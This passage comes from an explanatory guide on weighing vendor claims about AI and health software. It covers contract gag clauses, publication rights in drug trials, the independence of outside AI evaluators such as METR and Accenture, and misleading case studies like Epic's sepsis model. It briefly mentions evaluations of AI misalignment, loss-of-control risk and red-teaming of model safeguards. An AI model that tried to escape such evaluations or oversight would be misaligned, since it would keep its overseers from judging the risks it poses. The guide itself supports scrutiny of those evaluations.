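- It may protect its intellectual property, but no more broadly than necessary, and it must allow fair use of copyrighted material.
- It may forbid people to alter screenshots, except to annotate or resize them, and may limit them to the number they need to make their point.
- It may restrict what testers reveal about a product before release.

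The exception for parts that users do not see could matter more for AI than for older software. A hospital could describe a wrong dose that appeared on the screen, but the vendor might be able to stop it from publishing the hidden instructions that caused the error.

Developers may not make, renew or enforce a contract that breaks the rule. They don't have to rewrite an old contract until it is next renewed or amended, but they must tell customers every year that they will not enforce the forbidden terms. A hospital's contract may therefore still contain a gag clause that no longer binds the hospital.

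The rule covers only certified health software, according to *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022), a guide from ONC, the federal office that runs the scheme. In the invented example, the pharmacist who found wrong doses on a children's ward waited to publish because the vendor asked for a delay. The vendor probably could not have enforced that delay if the assistant were part of a certified record system, but the rule would not have helped the pharmacist if it were a separate, uncertified product. The rule also contains nothing about hold-harmless terms or the ownership of logs, and it does not stop a hospital that buys software from silencing its own employees.

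The rule has had little visible effect on journals. The American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Bapna, Miller and Ratwani, who counted screenshots in articles about the usability and safety of electronic health records. Screenshots appeared in 7.6% of articles before the rule and 7.5% after it, although the share of articles that would have benefited from one nearly doubled. The association suggests that many people do not know about their new rights. Slow contract renewals and the time it takes to publish research may also have contributed. Screenshots are a narrow measure, however, and hospitals may have begun to warn each other outside journals.

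The communications rule appears to remain in force as written. In October 2026 the government published a broad deregulatory rule for health software, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). It lists five sets of developer obligations that it changes, and communications is not among them. The new rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

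The deregulation could still weaken the protection indirectly. It removes many of the functions that developers could seek to have certified, so the communications rule may cover less software. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the deregulation also ends the requirement for AI "model cards". These cards gave users standard information about how an AI tool was built and tested. With less information from vendors, buyers will depend more on what other customers are free to tell them.

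### Publication rights in drug-trial contracts

Contracts can restrict researchers as well as customers. Researchers who test a product with a company's help often give the company rights over what they publish. The best figures on how common this is come from drug trials.

In *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, a Danish version of their 2006 study, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined the plans of 44 company-initiated trials from 1994 and 1995. In 22 of the plans, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 contained other constraints. None of the published trial reports mentioned these terms. The team found similar constraints in 44 plans from 2004.

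*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) studied 647 trials with industry involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 trial plans that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to review manuscripts or to disapprove them. The wording was often too vague for the researchers to separate the two rights, so this figure does not show how many companies had a veto.

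Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, obtained documents for 42 Danish trials approved in 2012 and 2013. The sponsor could review publications in 30 of the trials and delay them in 21, and in 13 the researchers had to comply with the sponsor's comments. The patient consent documents did not mention the constraints in any of the 30 trials that had them. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements themselves to see the trial plans, so they could not share their detailed data.

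These rights do not prove that companies suppressed results. Kasenda and colleagues found that 60% of the company-sponsored trials in their sample were published in journals, the same share as researcher-sponsored trials with some industry support. But counting published articles cannot detect delays or softened conclusions.

Published articles are a poor guide to the publication agreements behind them. Kasenda and colleagues compared 268 articles with their trial plans and found that 197 did not report the agreement. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the plans for 18 of those trials contained restrictions. Some parties may have renegotiated the terms after the ethics committee approved the plan. Even so, anyone who commissions or relies on a university's test of an AI system should ask for the publication clause itself.

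### What is known about AI contracts

Nobody outside the companies knows how common gag clauses are in contracts for AI systems. Large customers negotiate their own terms, which may be confidential. Politico's method would work for some of these contracts, because public hospitals and police forces often have to answer records requests. It would not work for contracts with private banks or clinics.

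The standard terms on a vendor's website are public, but a negotiated contract may override them. The standard terms matter most to outside testers, who often have only an ordinary account. For example, OpenAI's terms of use from January 2024 forbade users from bypassing its safety measures, but a tester may have to try bypassing them to find out whether they work. Vendors revise these pages, so a tester should save a copy of the version in force on the day of the test.

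*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue good-faith safety testers or suspend their accounts. This would help independent researchers more than it would help a hospital that has signed a confidentiality clause, and a company could withdraw a voluntary promise when the findings became embarrassing.

Terms that shift responsibility to the user have also reappeared with AI. AI scribes, for example, draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on these tools, reports that Ontario advises healthcare organisations to be cautious if a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", since healthcare is usually high-risk. A vendor with such a term could advertise to clinics and still argue after an accident that the clinic involved should not have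 relied on the product.

### Reading the contract and questioning the customer

It helps to read a contract with one fault in mind, such as a tenfold dosing error, and ask at each step whether the customer could report it to a regulator, another customer and the public. A lawyer should check the answers, because the law may override a clause or require reporting. The following order puts the terms that control the others first.

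1. List the documents that make up the contract and find out which prevails if they conflict. An order form may bring in web pages that the vendor can change later.
2. Read the definition of confidential information and its exceptions. Check whether it covers faults, screenshots, test results and the contract itself.
3. Look for bans on testing or on publishing tests, often under "restrictions" or "acceptable use".
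4. Read the terms on publicity and publication. Note whether the vendor may only comment on a report, or may also require changes, delay it or refuse it.
5. Find out who owns the logs, how long the vendor keeps them and whether the customer can export them and share totals.
6. Read the liability terms, including any uses that the vendor disclaims.
7. Check how long the duties last, since confidentiality often continues after the contract ends.

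A buyer who speaks to an existing customer will rarely see that customer's contract. The buyer should first ask the vendor for written permission for the customer to speak freely about faults, and then put these questions to the customer:

- If you had found a serious fault, would you be free to tell me about it?
- Does the vendor have to approve what you tell me, or will it see a record of this conversation?
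- Have you run any tests whose results you have not published, and who decided not to publish them?
- When you last reported a fault, did the vendor warn its other customers?
- Can you count the errors and the total number of uses from your own records?

A customer's refusal to answer does not show that the system has a fault, because a customer bound by a broad confidentiality clause would have to refuse even if the system had worked perfectly. The buyer should therefore ask the vendor, before the conversation, to let the customer answer. If the vendor refuses, the buyer can still use what the customer says about cost or training, but should not treat the absence of complaints as evidence of safety.

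## Judging results from early-access users and outside evaluators

Unlike hospitals and police forces, which sign contracts as buyers, early-access users and outside evaluators sign them to get access to a system, often before anyone else can use it. They also rely on the vendor for future access. Their findings therefore depend partly on whom the vendor selects, what it allows them to say, how long they have access and how much they want to be invited back.

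### How conditions of access affect findings

Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical medicine-list assistant gives a new version to 30 hospital pharmacists shortly before its release. It recruits them through its user forum, so they already like the product and know its weak points. They enter microgram doses by hand, for example, because the assistant sometimes confuses micrograms with milligrams. Their error counts may be accurate and still understate how many errors a pharmacist new to the assistant would encounter.

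The new version also has a fault that produces a dangerous dose in one of every 5,000 lists. A pharmacist who prepares 100 lists a day and has the version for five days has about a 10% chance of seeing such a dose. Ten weeks of access would raise the chance to 63%. As with the twelve hospitals, only the vendor, which receives every report, is likely to notice a pattern.

Reviewers' wish to be invited back can distort the published record even if none of them tones down a review. Imagine that 100 reviewers get early access to each new version of a product. Half of them publish any serious fault they find, and the other half report it only to the vendor. Every version is equally faulty, and each reviewer has a 40% chance of finding a serious fault, so the first launch produces 20 critical reviews. After each launch, the vendor replaces the reviewers who published criticism with newcomers, half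 of whom also publish any serious fault they find. The second launch produces 16 critical reviews and the fifth only about eight, so someone who followed the reviews would think the product had become much safer.

Reviewers who noticed this pattern might also start to censor themselves, and critical reviews would decline faster. An outsider would find the pattern hard to prove, because a vendor can have many reasons to change its testers. It helps to ask who had access to earlier versions and no longer does.

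### Tesla's agreements with its testers

The clearest official statement on such conditions concerns a car feature that Tesla calls Full Self-Driving. Tesla gave it to a limited number of employees and customers in October 2020. The car drives to a destination the driver chooses, responds to stop signs and traffic lights, and makes turns at intersections. Tesla called the feature a "beta", meaning an unfinished test version, but the testers used it on public roads.

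On 12 October 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to Tesla about reports that these testers had signed non-disclosure agreements. The agreements allegedly limited them from sharing negative information about the feature and from speaking with certain people. NHTSA (2021) said it relies on consumer reports to find safety defects, so it called any agreement that "may prevent or dissuade" testers from reporting safety concerns to it "unacceptable".

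By this standard, a regulator only needs to show that an agreement could have discouraged a report, not that it suppressed a particular one. NHTSA added that even limits on what testers say in public make it harder for the agency to obtain safety information. This is sensible, since a driver who would never file a complaint with the agency may still post a video of a car running a red light.

NHTSA attached an order that required Tesla to:

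- describe how testers accepted the agreements, and whether the process differed for employees
- hand over every such agreement with testers who were not employees
- hand over every such agreement with employees
- state whether owners had to accept similar terms to use Autopilot, Tesla's more widely available driver-assistance system, and supply copies of any such terms

The order covered any agreement or licence, "signed or otherwise accepted", that limited or discouraged discussion of the feature, so Tesla had to include terms that testers had accepted by tapping a screen. A Tesla officer had to answer under oath by 1 November. A late or incomplete answer could cost Tesla $22,992 a day, up to about $115 million, and falsifying or withholding information could lead to prison.

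Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said publicly in September 2021 that testers were ignoring the agreement and that Tesla probably did not need one. Tesla stopped requiring the agreement around the time of the letter, as it opened the programme to more drivers. The timing does not show whether the regulator, the press coverage or the expansion caused the change. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with the feature because it could behave unsafely at intersections, for example by not stopping fully at a stop sign.

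Many testers did post videos of the feature's mistakes, so Musk had a point. But viewers could not tell how many others had kept quiet because of the agreement. Ending the agreement also did not change how Tesla chose its testers. When Tesla expanded the programme in October 2021, it began with customers who had a perfect score on its own measure of careful driving, which would make any crash statistics from the group look better. Most buyers cannot demand answers under oath as NHTSA did, but they can ask a vendor for a blank copy of the agreement its testers signed.

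### What evaluators of frontier models agree to

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, control who may test them before release. Outside evaluators usually have limited time, model access and technical information.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes some of the company's terms for outside evaluators. Under these terms, evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish to protect confidential information and check accuracy. OpenAI offers all of them compensation that doesn't depend on their results, either in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline.

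The contract excerpts that accompany this description give OpenAI broader power. Evaluators need written approval before they publish, and the excerpts do not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. Work that evaluators produce with an unreleased model counts as confidential, and the definition includes individual "versions and snapshots" of a model. If an evaluator finds a fault in a test version and OpenAI releases only a corrected version, the evaluator might still need permission to describe the fault. One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator could need permission to tell readers about these limits. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and some evaluators may have negotiated better terms.

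OpenAI lists three detailed reports that evaluators published after OpenAI had reviewed them, including one on GPT-5 by the nonprofit METR. These show that it does approve substantial reports, but not whether it refused others or how the drafts changed. It disclosed more when reviewers assessed how it had estimated the worst misuse of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the rest.

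METR, which studies whether AI developers could lose control of their most advanced systems, relies mainly on donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. But these companies give it access to their models and many free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of a model. METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so it would lose something of value if a company ended the relationship.

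In 2026 METR worked under at least three sets of publication terms. For its Frontier Risk Report in May, it tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside those companies. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), notes that the arrangement included a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a page that summarises METR's posts. Under such terms a company can withhold non-public evidence supporting an unwelcome conclusion, even though it cannot rewrite the conclusion itself.

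In a smaller engagement, the company had more power over the review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from an internal report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. METR reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments led to minor changes but altered no conclusion. Readers know this only because METR disclosed it.

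### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

By autumn Anthropic had promised outsiders much deeper access. METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen staff interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

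METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not be surprising. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the report states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

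Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That explanation is plausible because the study was about what makes AI research faster, so the most informative evidence may also have been the most useful to a rival. But readers cannot check it without seeing the evidence.

METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended heavily on it. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the case rests on METR's judgement. If METR had been unable to mention the redactions, readers might have mistaken the remaining evidence for the whole case.

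METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from models available in July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own threshold for early warning. Anthropic had expanded METR's access between the two reviews. This is one company and one evaluator, but it shows that companies do not always stop working with evaluators who criticise them publicly.

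A vendor's right to block a report also makes published praise weaker evidence, because the vendor may have blocked harsher reports. It gives readers no reason to doubt criticism that was published anyway. Keeping unreleased models secret protects vendors, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to count evaluations that never led to a report. For example, METR (2026) explains in a note on its security practices that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and that they refer to it by a codename.

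The table compares the published terms.

| Engagement | Payment | What the company could do to the report | What readers learn about changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evaluators, terms published November 2025 | Money or credits offered to all | Review it and refuse approval | Depends on what OpenAI lets the evaluator disclose |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No company funding; free tokens | Withhold non-public evidence, but not edit | That the companies had this right |
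| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | No company funding; free tokens | Veto or redact any part | That Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | No company funding; free tokens | Redact non-public information | That Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and which findings this affected |

Anthropic had more power over the October review than over the November assessment. But it left the October review intact, and the November assessment had the more obvious redactions. A reader who judged independence by the number of blacked-out passages would therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

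### FrontierMath and a tie disclosed late

A contract can also stop an evaluator from revealing who paid. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch first disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark after this announcement, in a revised version of its paper. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

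In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Its agreement had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors earlier. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a separate set that OpenAI could not see. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, personally believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

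When Epoch tested the public version of o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The gap between this score and OpenAI's December result does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model and used more computing power. The first version of Epoch's paper disclosed no tie to OpenAI. FrontierMath was a laboratory test, but the same kind of contract clause could hide the sponsor of a hospital study.

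### Accenture as customer and evaluator

Anthropic publicly disclosed its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They would try to provoke harmful behaviour in models and test safeguards, and could also check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

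Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), the company said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither yet existed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a version of this, in which a federal body would assign auditors and fund them through industry fees.

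Accenture was already a large customer, with the biggest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). These ties may be a more serious conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. Accenture could afford to lose the fee, since its revenue is about $70 billion a year. But it also sells services built on Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe could drive away its clients.

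One argument for still choosing Accenture is that it helps businesses and governments install AI. Anthropic says Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI will inform the evaluation. A consultant who has watched a bank's staff misuse a model may think of a test that a laboratory researcher would miss. The arrangement could therefore help find faults while providing only weak evidence that the model is safe.

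Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets these criteria is a question of what "depend" means. The firm would survive without Anthropic, but the staff whose work is built around Claude would have to retrain.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on the same day as the Accenture announcement, sets a stricter rule. Under this open letter, which has more than 100 signatories, evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the company, a condition Accenture clearly does not meet.

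### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators with deep access still need employees to explain what internal data mean and to point out what is missing. Employees who fear for their jobs may say little, even if the evaluator has a good contract.

This concern became public in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not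 about safety concerns or speaking out".

An outsider cannot settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. A company must be able to act when an employee mishandles secrets, and an evaluator who receives information through an improper channel may endanger future access. But the dismissals could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI was fully justified. The three said in a letter that they feared communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who is unsure which remarks to METR are allowed can avoid the risk by saying nothing to METR.

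Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would reduce that uncertainty. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published three weeks before the dismissals, calls for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". However, it demands protection against retaliation only for the evaluators, not for the employees who talk to them.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has asked companies in an open letter to give evaluators full editorial control, embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them contact the board directly. It also asks that redactions protect only certain critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Anthropic had a much broader right in METR's November assessment, where it could redact any non-public information.

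The letter cites AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. Among other things, AEF-1 bars the company that supplies the system from having "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. It includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The Forum names METR's Frontier Risk Report as an early use of the standard.

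Its main critic, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, argued in November that many of the Forum's members are closely tied to one another, to the AI industry and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, 2026). People involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1. In December, Bak-Coleman argued that this standard is full of loopholes (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, 2026).

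One objection is that the checklist's employment question covers only whether staff who work on an evaluation "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month can answer no, and so can someone with a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator in METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist answer was still no. That answer was accurate, which supports the objection. But Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's disclosures in the same report, so METR told its readers more than the question required.

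AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose any stake the competitor holds. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, or that it still holds its stake. If a rival controlled an evaluator, the evaluator would probably be too harsh, which would mislead a buyer comparing two products as much as undue praise would.

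Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues and about donors who own stakes in AI companies. In an invented example from the post, an evaluator receives funding from his father's charity, his father has invested in the company under test, and his sister, who co-founded the company, offers him a job during the evaluation. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

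The hardest objection to answer is that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' hope of future access. An evaluator can disclose a job offer and withdraw from the work, but every evaluator who needs a company's unreleased models has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A better form would not remove that reason, which would weaken only if someone other than the company decided which evaluators got access again.

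The second post appeared on 3 December 2026, so the Forum has had little time to respond. It could argue that the general duty to disclose potential conflicts already covers a job offer or a sister's shares. That duty would be enough for a conscientious evaluator, but specific questions help most with people who are careless or reluctant to disclose. A stronger defence is that few people know how to test frontier models and many of them learned at the companies that build them, so a ban on recent ties could exclude much of the available expertise. Bak-Coleman cites a rule from American cardiology that avoids this problem. When two heart associations draw up joint guidance, an expert with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

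### Questions for an evaluator's report

A vendor's statement that "outside experts tested the system" leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to know. A useful report answers these questions:

- Who chose the evaluator, and did the vendor drop anyone who had tested earlier versions?
- Which version did the evaluator test, for how long and over how many uses, and is it the version on sale?
- What did the evaluator receive from the vendor, including credits, free tokens and access, and what other business do they do together?
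- Has anyone on the team worked for the vendor or a competitor in the past four years, or discussed a job with either?
- Could the vendor veto, change, redact or delay the report, and did it?
- Which conclusions depend on evidence that readers cannot see?
- Could the vendor's employees speak to the evaluator in private, and under what written rules?
- Has the evaluator done other work for the vendor that remains unpublished?
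- Could the evaluator have reported a danger to a regulator without the vendor's permission?

If the report leaves a question open, the reader should ask the evaluator directly. An evaluator who is not allowed to answer can usually say so, and a buyer should record that reply next to the result in the safety case.

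## Checking how the customers in a partner case study were chosen

A partner case study often has no outside evaluator. The vendor picks a customer that is doing well, chooses which months and which measure to report, and describes the results together with the customer.

### The best three of twenty

Suppose 20 hospitals install software that is meant to reduce medication errors but has no effect. Their error rates will still change, because nurses leave, wards fill up and some years are luckier than others. If these chance changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about two thirds of the hospitals will see their error rate rise or fall by less than 10 points, and a few will see a much larger change.

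The vendor writes up the three hospitals that improved most. On average, the best of 20 such results is an improvement of 18.7 points, the second best 14.1 and the third 11.3, so the three average about 15 points. A reader who assumed the three were chosen at random would calculate that luck produces an average this high only about once in 200 tries. The average for all 20 hospitals would usually be within 5 points of zero.

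The more customers a vendor has, the better the results from its best three will look. The table gives the expected figure for the best three customers when a product has no effect, with the same variation between sites.

| Number of customers | Average improvement at the best three |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 points |
| 10 | 11 points |
| 20 | 15 points |
| 50 | 19 points |
| 170 | 24 points |

Selection also inflates the results of products that work. If the software really cut errors by 5 points at all 20 hospitals, the three with the best results would show a cut of about 20 points.

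The choice of period can mislead even when nobody intends it. Hospitals tend to buy safety software after an unusually high number of errors, and the number usually falls afterwards whether or not they buy anything. A case study that compares the months before and after the purchase will make the software appear to have caused that fall.

Extra measures give the vendor more results to choose from. If each of the 20 hospitals tracks wrong doses, missed allergies and late medicines, the vendor has 60 results, and the best three will average about 20 points. This assumes that the three measures vary independently, but in practice they would be related, so the gain from choosing among them would be smaller.

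### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient-record software most US hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The model updates the score every 20 minutes from the patient's record, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set.

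Epic reported that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but not how many of its alerts are false.

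Epic built its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, but from only three healthcare organisations, which it did not name, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. More patients from the same three would not have shown how the model performs at other organisations.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Across 38,455 hospitalisations, they found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these, and the model missed 1,709 (67%), although it sent alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Roughly 6,900 hospitalisations therefore had an alert, and about 840 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have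 had to check about eight patients to find one case.

Much of the dispute that followed was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition, but called that definition imprecise and of little clinical use.

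The timing matters because the model's score can depend on what doctors have already done. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score at 12:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 1:00. This counts as predicting sepsis 40 minutes early, even though the doctor already suspected it before the score rose.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan to measure how much a model's AUC could depend on which scores were counted. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, it fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. The model has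 less information that early in a stay, which may explain part of the drop, but a vendor could truthfully have published any of the three figures.

Tech Brew (2021) reported Epic's reply that the 2021 study was hypothetical and lacked the validation and tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. This is a fair reason for a hospital to test the model on its own patients. It also means that Epic's figures from three other organisations could be of little use in predicting how the model will perform for a new buyer.

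### Epic's payments and the hospitals it named

In July 2021 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the scheme, an "honor roll" that Epic started in 2017. Hospitals that adopted the algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Glenn Cohen, a health-law specialist at Harvard, told STAT that Epic had not published the criteria for the payments.

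Epic answered that the programme was voluntary and that it did not charge for the sepsis model. A hospital on the honor roll had to use a model to predict sepsis early, but this could be another vendor's or the hospital's own. Epic's spokesperson also said that deaths from sepsis had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health and by 7% at Yale, and that several studies by other users had found benefits.

Nobody has shown that the payments caused the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The payments rewarded hospitals for adopting software, not for reporting good results, and the different definitions of sepsis explain at least part of the gap. But the payments may have affected the evidence indirectly by bringing in more customers, which would have given Epic more results to choose from. A hospital that earns money by running a sepsis model also has less reason to investigate whether it works.

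The figures for Prisma and Yale are hard to interpret, partly because the statement that Becker's quotes gives no dates, comparison group or number of deaths for either. Epic said at the time that 170 customers used the model, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. If each customer had about 100 sepsis deaths a year and the model did nothing, chance alone would cut deaths by 22% or more from one year to the next at about ten customers, and by 7% or more at about fifty. The percentage change would vary less at a health system with many more deaths, so a 22% fall there would be harder to attribute to luck.

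The two falls may still be real. A hospital can save lives with a mediocre model if the project makes staff look for sepsis more often, and an AUC would not show that benefit. STAT found hospitals that reported benefits for patients after refining the model, though this took at least a year. But without results from the other 168 customers, a reader cannot tell whether the falls came from the model, the extra attention or chance.

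### Later studies and the revised model

Later work confirmed that the model's results depend heavily on the hospital. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the model at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A vendor that picked a hospital with healthier patients for its case study would therefore get a better result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined the outside studies of the original model and found an AUC of 0.65, close to Michigan's figure.

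Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It was trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it with their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model, and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, fell within that range.

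The researchers also ran the original model silently on the same patients, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 at one health system to 0.84 at another. Epic could therefore have picked one site and truthfully reported an AUC of 0.84 for a model that scored 0.63 at Michigan in 2021.

The second version still produces many false alerts. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The study did not test whether the model saves lives.

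The choice of measure also matters for the new version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 based on each patient's highest score before sepsis began, which is the usual method, and 0.62 based on every score the model produced. The usual method fits a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, while the stricter one is closer to the situation of a nurse who gets an alert and has to decide whether to act on it now.

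Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the better version in August 2025, but that more than 100 organisations still used the original. A hospital that reads about good results from "Epic's sepsis model" should therefore ask which version produced them.

### OpenAI and Penda Health

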